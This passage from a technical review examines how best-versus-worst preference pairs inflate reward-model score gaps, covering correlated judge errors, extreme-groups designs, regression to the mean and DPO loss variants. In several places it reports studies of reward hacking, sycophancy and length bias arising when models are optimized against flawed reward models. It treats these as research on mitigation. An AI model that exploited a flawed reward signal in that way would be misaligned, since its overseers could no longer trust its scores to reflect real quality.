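*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) describes the double estimator as biased downward, since its expected result, 0.76, is less than the best action's value of 1. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) explains that the expected result is an average of the actions' true values, weighted by how often the first set picks each one, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But 0.76 is exactly what the chosen action is worth on average, and someone checking a preference pair wants that number because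 they need to know how good the selected responses are.

A better estimate of a state's value changes what a Q-learning agent does, because the agent uses it to revalue the actions that led to that state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trained two separate value functions for 57 Atari games. Its agents overestimated less and scored better overall than Double DQN, which only partly separates selection from evaluation. DPO, by contrast, never uses the size of the score gap, so a second score helps only if the developer uses it to drop or relabel pairs.

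### Keeping, dropping or relabeling a pair

In the worked example with n = 5 and a reliability of 0.5, the average score gap is 3.29, of which 1.64 is true. Let a second reward model be as accurate as the first, and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors on responses to the same prompt. The gap that the second model is expected to give the same pair is:

[λ + (1 − λ)ρ] × first gap

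The table applies to pairs with a first gap of 3.29, of which 5% have the wrong label. If the errors are independent, the second gap averages 1.64, which is the true gap. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the second gap averages 2.63, so 60% of the original error remains.

| Correlation of errors | Average second gap | Pairs the second model ranks the other way | Wrong labels this catches |
|---|---|---|---|
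| 0 | 1.64 | 17% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 2.63 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2.96 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

High agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the check works. At a correlation of 0.6, the second model confirms 98.6% of the labels and misses nearly all the wrong ones.

When an independent second model contradicts the first, it is usually wrong. It ranks 17% of pairs the other way, but only about 18% of those have the wrong label, because the first model's gap is large and the second model makes errors too. Relabeling all of them would introduce more than four wrong labels for each one it corrected. If the two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the expected true gap is (D₁ + D₂) / 3, where D₁ and D₂ are the two score gaps. Relabeling makes sense only when this is negative, which means the second model must prefer the other response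 by a wider gap than the first model's. That happens in about 1 pair in 450.

Dropping the pairs is safer. It cuts label error from 5% to 2.4% and raises the average true gap from 1.64 to 1.82, but most of the discarded pairs had the right label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked public preference datasets with a separate reward model, which ranked a noticeable share of pairs the other way in most task categories. The paper cites this as support for filtering by reward. The example also supports filtering, but it shows why the share of reversed pairs isn't an estimate of label error.

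When the second model's scores are used to choose which pairs to keep, they also overstate the gap in those pairs. The kept pairs have an average gap of 2.18 by the second model's scores, but their true average gap is 1.82. An unbiased estimate for the final dataset would need a third measurement.

A developer who can score all five responses with both models can do better by averaging the scores before choosing the pair. If the models' errors are independent, averaging raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the true gap to 1.90. Label error at the average gap falls to 1%, and the developer keeps every pair. Using the second model only to check the chosen pair takes less compute, because it scores just two responses per prompt, and it lets the developer measure how much the first model's gaps are inflated.

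Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested averaging judges' scores to choose the best of 32 answers from a very small model on each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge's score, and the average scores were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores led to clearly better choices than the plain average. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

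### How far reward models share errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that a second reward model has to differ from the first in more than its fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of n responses and the others to score its choice. Models from a different pretrained copy gave the chosen response much lower scores than the picker did. Models from the same copy gave scores closer to the picker's and overestimated the response.

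Two reward models from different copies chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. This is encouraging for using a second scorer, since one model often overrates responses that another does not. But all 25 models learned from the same preference data and shared some faults. Language models trained against averages of these reward models still wrote overlong summaries and formulaic answers.

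Later measurements cover general-purpose models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine of them on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For J judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would be equally useful is:

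J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind without limit would raise it only to about 2.6.

Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. This is close to the 0.6 in the table, but it is probably too high. True quality was unknown, so they measured each model's error against another reward model, and any error in that reference model looks like an error shared by the whole panel. For example, if the panel's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the reference model's independent errors have a variance of 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.53.

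Afrin and Shihab show that two measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but good measures are hard to find. The two reward models they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for a checkable answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, but for forecasting, a task less similar to reward modeling. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Part of any such correlation comes from events that no forecaster could foresee, which have no equivalent when a reward model judges a finished response.

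A more accurate second model may not be more independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour text from the language model they were built on, regardless of the preference data they were trained on. This bias matters mainly when the candidates come from several models, as in some of the recipes described earlier.

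The best second reward model might be one with the opposite fault, such as underrating long answers if the first overrates them. A developer would already have to know about the first model's fault to choose such a model.

Scores alone can't reveal a fault that all the models share, however much the scores agree or disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Suppose every reward model adds half a point for a bulleted list. The scores would be exactly the same if the models had no such bias and lists really made responses half a point better.

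The same ambiguity affects estimates of reliability. A developer who assumes that the two models' errors are independent can estimate λ by dividing the second gap by the first. In the worked example, 1.64 divided by 3.29 gives the correct value of 0.5. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the developer would shrink the scores far too little.

### Fresh test items for models that rewrite their own instructions

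Hu and Tang tested corrections for the winner's curse in complete runs of repeated selection. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites and scored them on a selection set of 16 to 256 items. Under the greedy rule, it adopted the best rewrite if that rewrite scored higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured accuracy on 600 other items that were not used in the selection.

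In their pre-registered runs, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. In one 16-item setting, where the task was sorting bank queries, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

Hu and Tang scored the starting and later instructions on 64 items not used in selection, which removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, so a gain of a few points would still be hard to confirm.

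They also tried two rules meant to improve the selection itself. The first, a Bayes gate, adopted a rewrite only if its estimated gain was still positive after shrinkage, with the amount of shrinkage based partly on a pilot run. The second, select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 items, the gate ended 2.1 points below greedy selection and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign that either rule beats greedy selection.

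Select-then-confirm has a drawback here, because it leaves only eight items for choosing and eight for confirming. Hu and Tang suggest another possible reason. The current instruction was selected partly by luck, so its score is inflated too, and a new rewrite has to beat that inflated score on the same items. Greedy selection may therefore already be more conservative than it looks. Their experiments don't isolate this effect.

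These experiments select instructions rather than training pairs, and the errors come from a different source. An instruction's score is wrong because 16 items are a small sample, so scoring it on new items brings new errors. A reward model would usually repeat its error if it scored the same response again, and using it to score more prompts doesn't independently check the selected pairs. An inflated score for the current instruction may also make it harder for a new one to replace it. Preference pairs don't have this problem because the developer chooses the pair for each prompt separately.

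### Repeated rounds with one scorer

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model through three rounds of iterative DPO. The first round used existing ranked responses. In the next two, the model wrote two responses per prompt and the same reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the winner.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
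|---|---|---|---|
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2. After three ordinary rounds, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the score on the harder Arena-Hard prompts had fallen even though both win rates had risen. The penalty kept the length near GPT-4's and recovered more than half of the loss on Arena-Hard. Each pair came from only two responses, so a scorer's bias can build up over rounds without extreme pairs.

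*AIPO* (2024) also reports that growing response length severely harms iterative training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), length-controlled win rates dropped in the third round, whether the scores came from the model's own probabilities or from a language model judge. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts may be the cause, which would be a different problem from reusing the same scorer.

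Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, kept the same reward model throughout and deliberately reversed 10% of the labels. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to label noise and to using each round's model as the next round's reference. The fixed reward model's errors could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Their "gold" reward comes from the same model that built the pairs, so it isn't an independent check. The win rates are better evidence because a different model judged them.

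*CREAM* (2024) addresses overconfidence in models that label their own responses. It gives less weight to labels that change from one round's model to the next. This can catch unstable judgments, but successive versions of a model share most of their errors, so it would miss a consistent preference for long answers.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the alternative of retraining the reward model every round. They used reinforcement learning with small models, and a larger gold reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled the latest language model's new responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model on those labels.

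With a single round, strong optimization eventually drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred when each run started again from the original language model. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels also beat a single round by a wide margin, even though each reward model had no more labels than the first, so the benefit came partly from labeling responses that the updated model had started to write, not only from having more data.

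Some over-optimization remained after four rounds. Starting each round from the previous round's model gave much worse results, because a better reward model couldn't reliably repair a language model that had already exploited an earlier reward model. A developer who replaces a faulty scorer late may also need to return to an earlier version of the language model.

### When new data reproduce the same error

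A natural way to get a second scorer is to split the preference data in half and train a reward model on each half. The two models will have different sampling noise, but they may still share an error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large this shared error can be.

In their construction, a decision maker chooses a number t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. Suppose the peak is 10 and lies at t = 0.99. The decision maker has plenty of data spread evenly over the range, but fits a single straight line through zero. The fitted line has a slope of 9.95 and a typical error of only 0.58 over the data.

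The line keeps rising, so the decision maker picks t = 1 and expects an outcome of 9.95. The actual outcome is 0. Fitting a second line to a separate sample doesn't help, because with enough data the two lines are identical and the second also predicts 9.95.

In preference data, t could be the length of a response as a share of the maximum allowed. Longer responses might be better until they hit the limit and break off mid-sentence. A reward model that had learned only that longer is better would be accurate on nearly all responses and badly wrong on the longest ones. Another model of the same type, trained on other people's judgments of other responses, would make the same error. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a large sample would pick out those longest responses.

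More flexible models aren't necessarily safe. To avoid fitting noise, developers constrain them in ways that pull estimates towards zero or an average where data are scarce, and options can be selected because of those errors too. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of matching refugees to cities in which no matching could raise employment, yet the standard methods predicted gains of around 60%.

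Splitting the data works when the second half supplies actual outcomes. In a randomized trial, these are the outcomes of people who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would have chosen. For a preference pair, the nearest equivalent is to have people grade the selected responses without seeing the reward model's scores.

### Where to spend human labels

Human grades are expensive, so it matters which responses get them. At n = 200, only 1 sampled response in 100 ends up in a best-versus-worst pair, so a developer who had people grade random responses would learn almost nothing about the ones used for training.

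A few hundred grades are enough to measure the average inflation. Suppose people grade both responses in 200 pairs from the worked example at n = 5, and their errors are as large as the reward model's but independent of them. The average graded gap would be about 1.64, with a standard error of 0.13, which is precise enough to distinguish the true gap from the 2.63 given by a second reward model with correlated errors. The developer could also test whether the reward model overstates the gap more when the chosen response is much longer.

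Guaranteeing a limit on the error of selected responses is much harder than estimating an average. Afrin and Shihab derived such a limit without assuming normally distributed errors, but with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs to label so that a judge becomes safe to optimize against. In their protocol, experts label a small number of outputs, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains against the corrected judge. Labeling typical outputs of the starting model can miss rare ones that the judge overrates, and training would make those more common.

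Their method, envelope sampling, starts with every reward within a chosen distance of the current judge's. For each output, it finds the highest probability that a model trained on any of those rewards would give that output, then sends outputs to the experts in proportion to these probabilities. One way to draw the sample is to train a model against the uncorrected judge, generate outputs from that model, and keep the less likely ones more often.

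They compare the two approaches in a simple case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Together, the bad outputs make up a fraction ε of what the starting model writes, and a label corrects the judge only on the output it belongs to. To find every bad output with probability 1 − δ, envelope sampling needs at most this many labels, provided that training pushes hard enough towards the judge's preferences:

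2(K + 1) ln(K / δ)

With 100 bad outputs and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,540. If one in a thousand of the starting model's responses is bad, their theorem implies that 71,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably still leave enough bad outputs uncorrected for strong optimization to make the model write mostly bad outputs. A real judge can generalize from one corrected example to similar ones, so both numbers should be smaller in practice.

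Dandapanthula and colleagues report that the method reduced reward hacking in clinical note writing and in a controlled test of sycophancy, while labeling the starting model's outputs did not. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the judge's reward, which a developer usually can't verify. If the true reward is further away, the sample may still miss the judge's worst errors.

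The envelope concentrates on outputs that a trained model might produce, so some plausible reward rates most of them highly. It would rarely include the lowest-scored of 200 responses. A developer building best-versus-worst pairs would have to reserve some labels for the rejected responses, where the damage appeared in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

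## Lessons from extreme-groups designs in psychology

Psychologists also have to decide who should get an expensive measurement. In an extreme-groups design, they give many people a cheap test and study only the highest and lowest scorers further. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) gives the example of a researcher who screens a large group with a depression scale, samples people from the top and bottom quarters, and uses their depression scores to predict how much alcohol they drink. Alfred Binet used the method in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent.

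Best-versus-worst pairing resembles an extreme-groups design, with the proxy score as the screening test. Psychologists have studied the benefits and distortions of this design, and some of their findings apply to preference pairs.

### What the design gains and distorts

For a fixed number of people in the final study, choosing extremes makes a real relationship easier to detect. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, give the size of the advantage over the same number of people drawn from the whole range:

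√(1 + xh/p)

Here p is the fraction of the population in each tail, x is the cutoff in standard deviations from the average, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The ratio applies to the test statistic's noncentrality, which measures how far a real relationship moves the statistic from zero.

| Each tail | x | h | Ratio | People from the whole range needed to match 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
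| 27% | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 175 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 218 |

Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and the researcher can study 100 people. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the relationship about 65% of the time if the people came from the whole range, 85% of the time if they came from the top and bottom 27%, and 91% of the time if they came from the top and bottom 20%. Sampling from the extremes helps because the slope of a line can be estimated more precisely from points that lie far apart.

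An extreme-groups design doesn't bias the raw slope, which is the expected change in the second measurement for each extra point on the first, but it inflates standardized measures such as the correlation. If a study keeps only the top and bottom quarters of scores on the first measurement, a correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.62. A researcher who reports 0.62 as the population correlation overstates how closely the two measurements are related.

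In the normal model, the slope of true quality on proxy score is λ whether the responses are extreme or typical, so a developer can estimate reliability by having people carefully grade best-versus-worst pairs. The correlation can't be used this way because it rises as the selected responses become more extreme, even though the reward model is no more accurate. In the worked example, where reliability is 0.5, the correlation between scores and true quality is 0.71 over all responses, 0.80 over the best and worst of five, and 0.94 over the best and worst of 200.

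Extreme-groups designs also miss any curve in the middle. If people with moderate depression drank the most, a study of the two ends could find no relationship. In the earlier example with two types of response, the calibration curve was an arch, and at n = 200 both the best- and worst-scored responses were nearly always of the poor type. Grading them would show that the scores were useless at the extremes, but not that the responses near the middle were better.

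Preacher and colleagues show that extreme scores are usually less reliable than middling ones, although some researchers defend the design by claiming the opposite. In their example of a 15-question test, with all questions of roughly medium difficulty, reliability was 0.81 over everyone, 0.42 within the middle half, and 0.35 within either outer quarter. When they combined the two outer quarters, it rose to 0.88, because people at opposite ends differ so much that the errors are small by comparison.

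A reward model could likewise separate the best responses from the worst almost perfectly but order the best ones poorly. A rubric that most good responses satisfy in full does little to rank them, much as a test with no hard questions does little to rank strong students. So even if people usually agree with best-versus-worst labels, their agreement is weak evidence that the top-scored response is the best.

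### When the middle has already been measured

The gain in power depends on the second measurement being expensive. If the researcher has already measured everyone on both variables, dropping the middle usually lowers power and gains nothing in return. Preacher and colleagues call this post hoc subgrouping and advise strongly against it. The loss can be small. With 27% tails, the remaining 54% of people carry about 95% of the information about the slope, and with 20% tails, the remaining 40% carry about 87%.

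When a developer builds preference pairs, all n responses have already been generated and scored, so discarding the middle ones is closer to post hoc subgrouping than to a true extreme-groups design. How much information this wastes depends on n. If the aim is to estimate a linear relationship between the score and some property of the responses, such as quality or length, then in the normal model the best and worst of five responses carry 77% of the information in all five, while the best and worst of 200 carry only about 8% of the information in all 200.

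Training on a response also takes computing time, so the developer has a legitimate reason to discard some. Training on all five responses means processing 2.5 times as many as best-versus-worst pairing does, and training on all 200 means processing 100 times as many. Using two well-separated responses is efficient when training is the bottleneck, but generating 200 responses to train on two is hard to justify when the bottleneck is sampling.

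However, information about the score differs from information about true quality. Using the middle-scoring responses would give a more precise estimate of the relationship between score and length, but it wouldn't remove a length bias.

### The 27% rule

Many psychologists keep the top and bottom 27% of scorers. The figure goes back to a derivation by T. L. Kelley that appeared in 1928. Kelley was working out only how large the two groups should be when a researcher selects them from N people by their scores on a first test, then compares the groups' averages on a second measurement.

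Smaller groups are further apart, but they contain fewer people. Each group's average on the first test is h/p standard deviations from the overall average, so the expected difference on the second measurement is proportional to h/p. The standard error of that difference is proportional to 1/√p. Dividing one by the other gives a test statistic proportional to:

h / √p

This is largest when h/p = 2x, which happens at p = 0.2702. The peak is broad, so tails of 10% or 50% would lower the test statistic by only 11% to 13%. The calculation assumes normal scores and a weak correlation. Preacher and colleagues cite later work in which the best fraction fell towards 21% as the correlation rose, and other work in which the fraction increased.

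The rule also assumes that the researcher replaces each score with a label, "high" or "low". Keeping the actual scores within the two groups gives a more powerful test. Best-versus-worst DPO similarly discards the reward model's scores and keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

The 27% figure doesn't transfer to choosing one pair per prompt. The number of pairs then stays the same however extreme they are, so the trade-off behind the rule disappears, and the formula for a fixed number of cases would always favour the most extreme pair. Xiao and colleagues got the best results with responses at μ ± 2σ, beyond which only about 2.3% of normal scores lie in each tail, whereas a 27% tail begins at 0.61σ. Their reason was that the lowest-scored responses did harm, which Kelley's calculation doesn't consider.

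The rule is more relevant to a developer who wants many pairs from one large sample. Applied to 200 responses, it would give 54 chosen and 54 rejected responses, with an average score gap of 3.46 in the worked example. Dividing the same 200 responses into groups of five and pairing the best and worst of each group would give 40 pairs with an average gap of 3.29, so the rule offers little advantage over ordinary practice.

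### Regression to the mean

People with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, because luck contributed to the first score and doesn't repeat. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who took the same test twice. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, 24% of the people who scored in the top or bottom quarter the first time did not do so the second time. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure was 31%.

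A study without a comparison group can mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that programmes for patients with unusually high costs or poor health are prone to this error, and that the more extreme the first measurement, the larger the expected change. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* illustrates the error with an imaginary trial of 50 patients whose quality of life stays the same, so any change in a patient's score is measurement error. If such a trial admitted only the lowest-scoring quarter of patients, and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.8, the average score would rise by a quarter of a standard deviation without any treatment.

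The same mistake can occur in several ways in preference training. Suppose a developer trains on best-versus-worst pairs with n = 5, samples a new response to each prompt, and compares its score with that of the old rejected response. In the worked example, the new responses would score 1.64 points higher on average even if training had done nothing, because a typical response scores higher than the worst of five. Half of that difference is error in the old score, and half is a real difference in quality that training did not cause.

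The same thing happens when a developer selects prompts. Suppose the model writes one response to each of many prompts, and the developer trains on the quarter with the lowest scores. If half of the variance in scores comes from chance in sampling and scoring, half of those prompts' average shortfall from the overall mean would disappear if the untrained model simply answered them again. A fair test of the training would compare the trained model's scores with the scores from that second sample.

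The score gap is also a misleading measure of progress. In the worked example, the gap would be only half as large on average if an independent second reward model scored the same pairs, so a developer shouldn't report the original gap as quality gained.

The problem is clearest when the measure is completely unreliable. *Regressive research* considers experiments that classify participants as aware or unaware of a hidden stimulus and then measure how well the "unaware" ones respond to it. If the awareness test were a coin toss, the "unaware" participants would still perform well, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they had processed the stimulus unconsciously. Similarly, if a reward model gave random scores, best-versus-worst pairs at n = 5 would have an average score gap of 2.3 standard deviations but no average difference in true quality.

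Regression to the mean also works backwards in time. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) points out that people with extreme scores in a replication had more moderate scores in the original test. If a developer selects pairs with reward model A and checks them with reward model B, B's score gaps will be smaller, but A's would have been smaller if the developer had selected with B. B's smaller gaps therefore don't show that B is stricter or more accurate than A.

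### Several pairs per prompt

The simplest way to use the middle-scoring responses is to make more pairs. Five responses can form ten pairs, but the average score gap over all ten is the same as for two random responses. In the worked example, the average gap is 1.60 and 25% of labels are wrong, compared with 3.29 and 8% for the best-versus-worst pair. The ten pairs also share five responses, so an error in one score affects four pairs.

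When several responses tie for the lowest grade, as often happens with coarse grades, a developer can add pairs without narrowing the grade gap between chosen and rejected responses. For the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models, Liu and colleagues allowed up to two rejected responses from among those with the lowest grade.

Extra pairs from the same prompts may add little variety. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on a small model that completed sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs raised the model's chrF score, which measures overlap with the original text, by 0.28 points. DPO on 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no gain. The paper attributes this to repeated exposure to the same prompts, but the differences are tiny and the experiment is too small to settle the matter.

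### Ranked lists and ties

A ranked-list loss uses all the responses to a prompt at once. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a sequence of choices in which the best response is chosen from the full set, the second-best from those that remain, and so on. Training makes the whole sequence more likely.

With noisy scores, much of that sequence is unreliable, and a strict ranking records even near-ties as definite results. In the worked example at n = 5, the top two scores differ by 0.94 on average, and a pair with that gap has a 32% chance of being in the wrong order. The second and third scores differ by 0.70 on average, and the chance for a pair with that gap is 36%.

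Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, use a loss that leaves ties alone. Let r_i be DPO's implicit reward for response i, β log(π / π_ref). For each response that beats at least one other, the loss is:

−log [ exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + sum of exp(r_k) over all strictly worse responses k) ]

With three right answers and five wrong ones, each right answer is compared with all five wrong ones but not with the other right answers. When there are only two responses and one is clearly better, the formula reduces to the DPO loss. The method is called GraphDPO because the comparisons form a graph.

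They sampled eight answers per prompt and compared GraphDPO with DPO on the best-versus-worst pair and with two ranked-list methods, PRO and LiPO. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best versus worst of 8 | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
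| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

GraphDPO beat DPO by 4.6 to 5.4 points, while PRO, which forces tied responses into an order, barely differed from DPO on two of the three tests. Using more of the responses helped most when the loss didn't rank tied ones against each other.

Every answer in the mathematics experiments was either right or wrong, so the results don't show that middling responses are useful. The gain came from using all the right and wrong answers instead of one of each, and it levelled off early. On GSM8K, GraphDPO reached 88.8% with two answers per prompt, 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight.

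The programming problems did have intermediate scores, since a program could pass some of its tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that improvement over the original model was 16.8 points on problems with two distinct score levels and 36.2 on those with four or more. But the baseline is the untrained model, which may have more room to improve on problems where its scores vary more. A comparison with DPO on the same groups of problems would be better evidence.

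Scores in these experiments came from checking the answers, so they contained little proxy error. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a developer would have to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. The method allows fractional weights for uncertain comparisons, which would be suitable here, but the researchers didn't test them.

### Margin-aware losses

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes DPO's label as a target that gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected one 0, whether the preference was strong or slight. Margin-aware losses, such as DPO with an offset, use the score gap to restore some of the information about how strong the preference was.

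In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared several such losses on UltraFeedback preferences with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the reward model UltraRM to measure how often each trained model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Wins against DPO, by UltraRM | AlpacaEval 2 |
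|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Each pair weighted by its score gap | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Margin from comparisons between pairs | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Using the score gap as a margin appears to help much more when measured by UltraRM than by AlpacaEval, where the gain of 0.7 points is within the uncertainty. AlpacaEval's independent judge is the safer guide, because UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, the same collection that supplied the score gaps. UltraRM therefore probably shares some of the errors in those gaps and would reward a model for learning them.

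The margin helped more clearly when data were scarce. With 5,000 pairs, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.7% to 10.4%. Using the size of the gap may help more when there are too few pairs for the model to learn which preferences are strong.

Weighting each pair by its score gap did no better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. This weighting gives a pair with a gap of 6 six times the influence of a pair with a gap of 1. If some of the widest gaps come from unusually large errors, those errors get the most influence. Ordinary DPO avoids this because it starts every pair with the same weight.

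The last method in the table replaces score gaps with judgments about pairs. An annotator sees two preference pairs and decides which shows the stronger preference. The model then has to separate the two responses in the stronger pair by more than it currently separates those in the weaker one. This method may not avoid the winner's curse. For the results in the table, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback scores to decide which pair was stronger, so a pair whose gap was inflated by error would still count as a strong preference.

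In the experiment with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini compared the responses in each pair, providing a second measurement. Using these comparisons gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.1%, against 10.4% for the score-gap margin. The difference is too small to show which is better, but the new comparisons don't automatically carry over the errors in the original scores.

### Matching the scores directly

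Reward-model distillation goes further and trains the language model to reproduce the score gap. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use a squared loss:

[ score gap − (r_c − r_r) ]²

Here r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The target is finite, whereas a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss on separate pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum can give almost no probability to the chosen responses and nearly all of it to text that never appeared in training. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but not where it ends.

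They tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model to define quality. They used its labels to build seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained a reward model on each set and distilled its scores. Distillation beat DPO when the longer summary won no more than half the time, and distillation from a single reward model also did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

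When shorter summaries usually won, an ensemble of five reward models did even better. The reward models were trained on samples with different length preferences, and the language model could match whichever one fitted it best, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model. The language model often matched a reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the training data. The ensemble worked because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training gave no gain.

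Without a deliberate bias, distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, models distilled from one reward model beat the starting model 65.6% of the time and those distilled from an ensemble beat it 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, the single-reward-model version and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested score matching without proxy error by using one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to define quality and to score the training responses. They compared DPO with the squared loss and with a softer version that converts scores into probabilities before matching them. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point on new prompts.

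| Training | Responses per prompt | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Matching probabilities | 2 | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Matching probabilities | 4 | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Squared loss | 2 | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Squared loss | 4 | 60.1% | 76.1% |

Even with perfect scores, using the size of the scores didn't beat DPO, and using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference. The squared loss may have done worst because it pushes the model's margin back down whenever it exceeds the target. These results conflict with the more favourable ones from Fisch and colleagues, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why.

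Sun and colleagues also trained a new reward model on the preference pairs and optimized against its scores while sampling fresh responses. The 8B model's win rate was 57.3%, lower than the 78.6% it reached with the true scores and the 70.5% it reached with DPO directly on the pairs. As training continued, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true ones fell.

### How selection inflates the targets

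The winner's curse inflates the gap between the best- and worst-scored responses. DPO ignores the size of this gap, but a distillation loss that matches the gap trains the model to reproduce the inflation. The rule about unbiased slopes doesn't apply here, because it holds when researchers select people on the predictor. Distillation predicts the score, so choosing responses by score selects on the outcome, which exaggerates the slope.

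Suppose errors are random and the language model can learn only one thing, the number of points of score, b, that a point of true quality is worth. The squared loss is smallest at:

b = average of (score gap × true gap) / average of (true gap)²

In the worked example, b = 2 / 2 = 1 for random pairs, so the errors cancel. For best-versus-worst pairs, b rises to 6.16 / 4.08, or about 1.5, at n = 5 and to 1.9 at n = 200, so the model learns to exaggerate every difference in quality.

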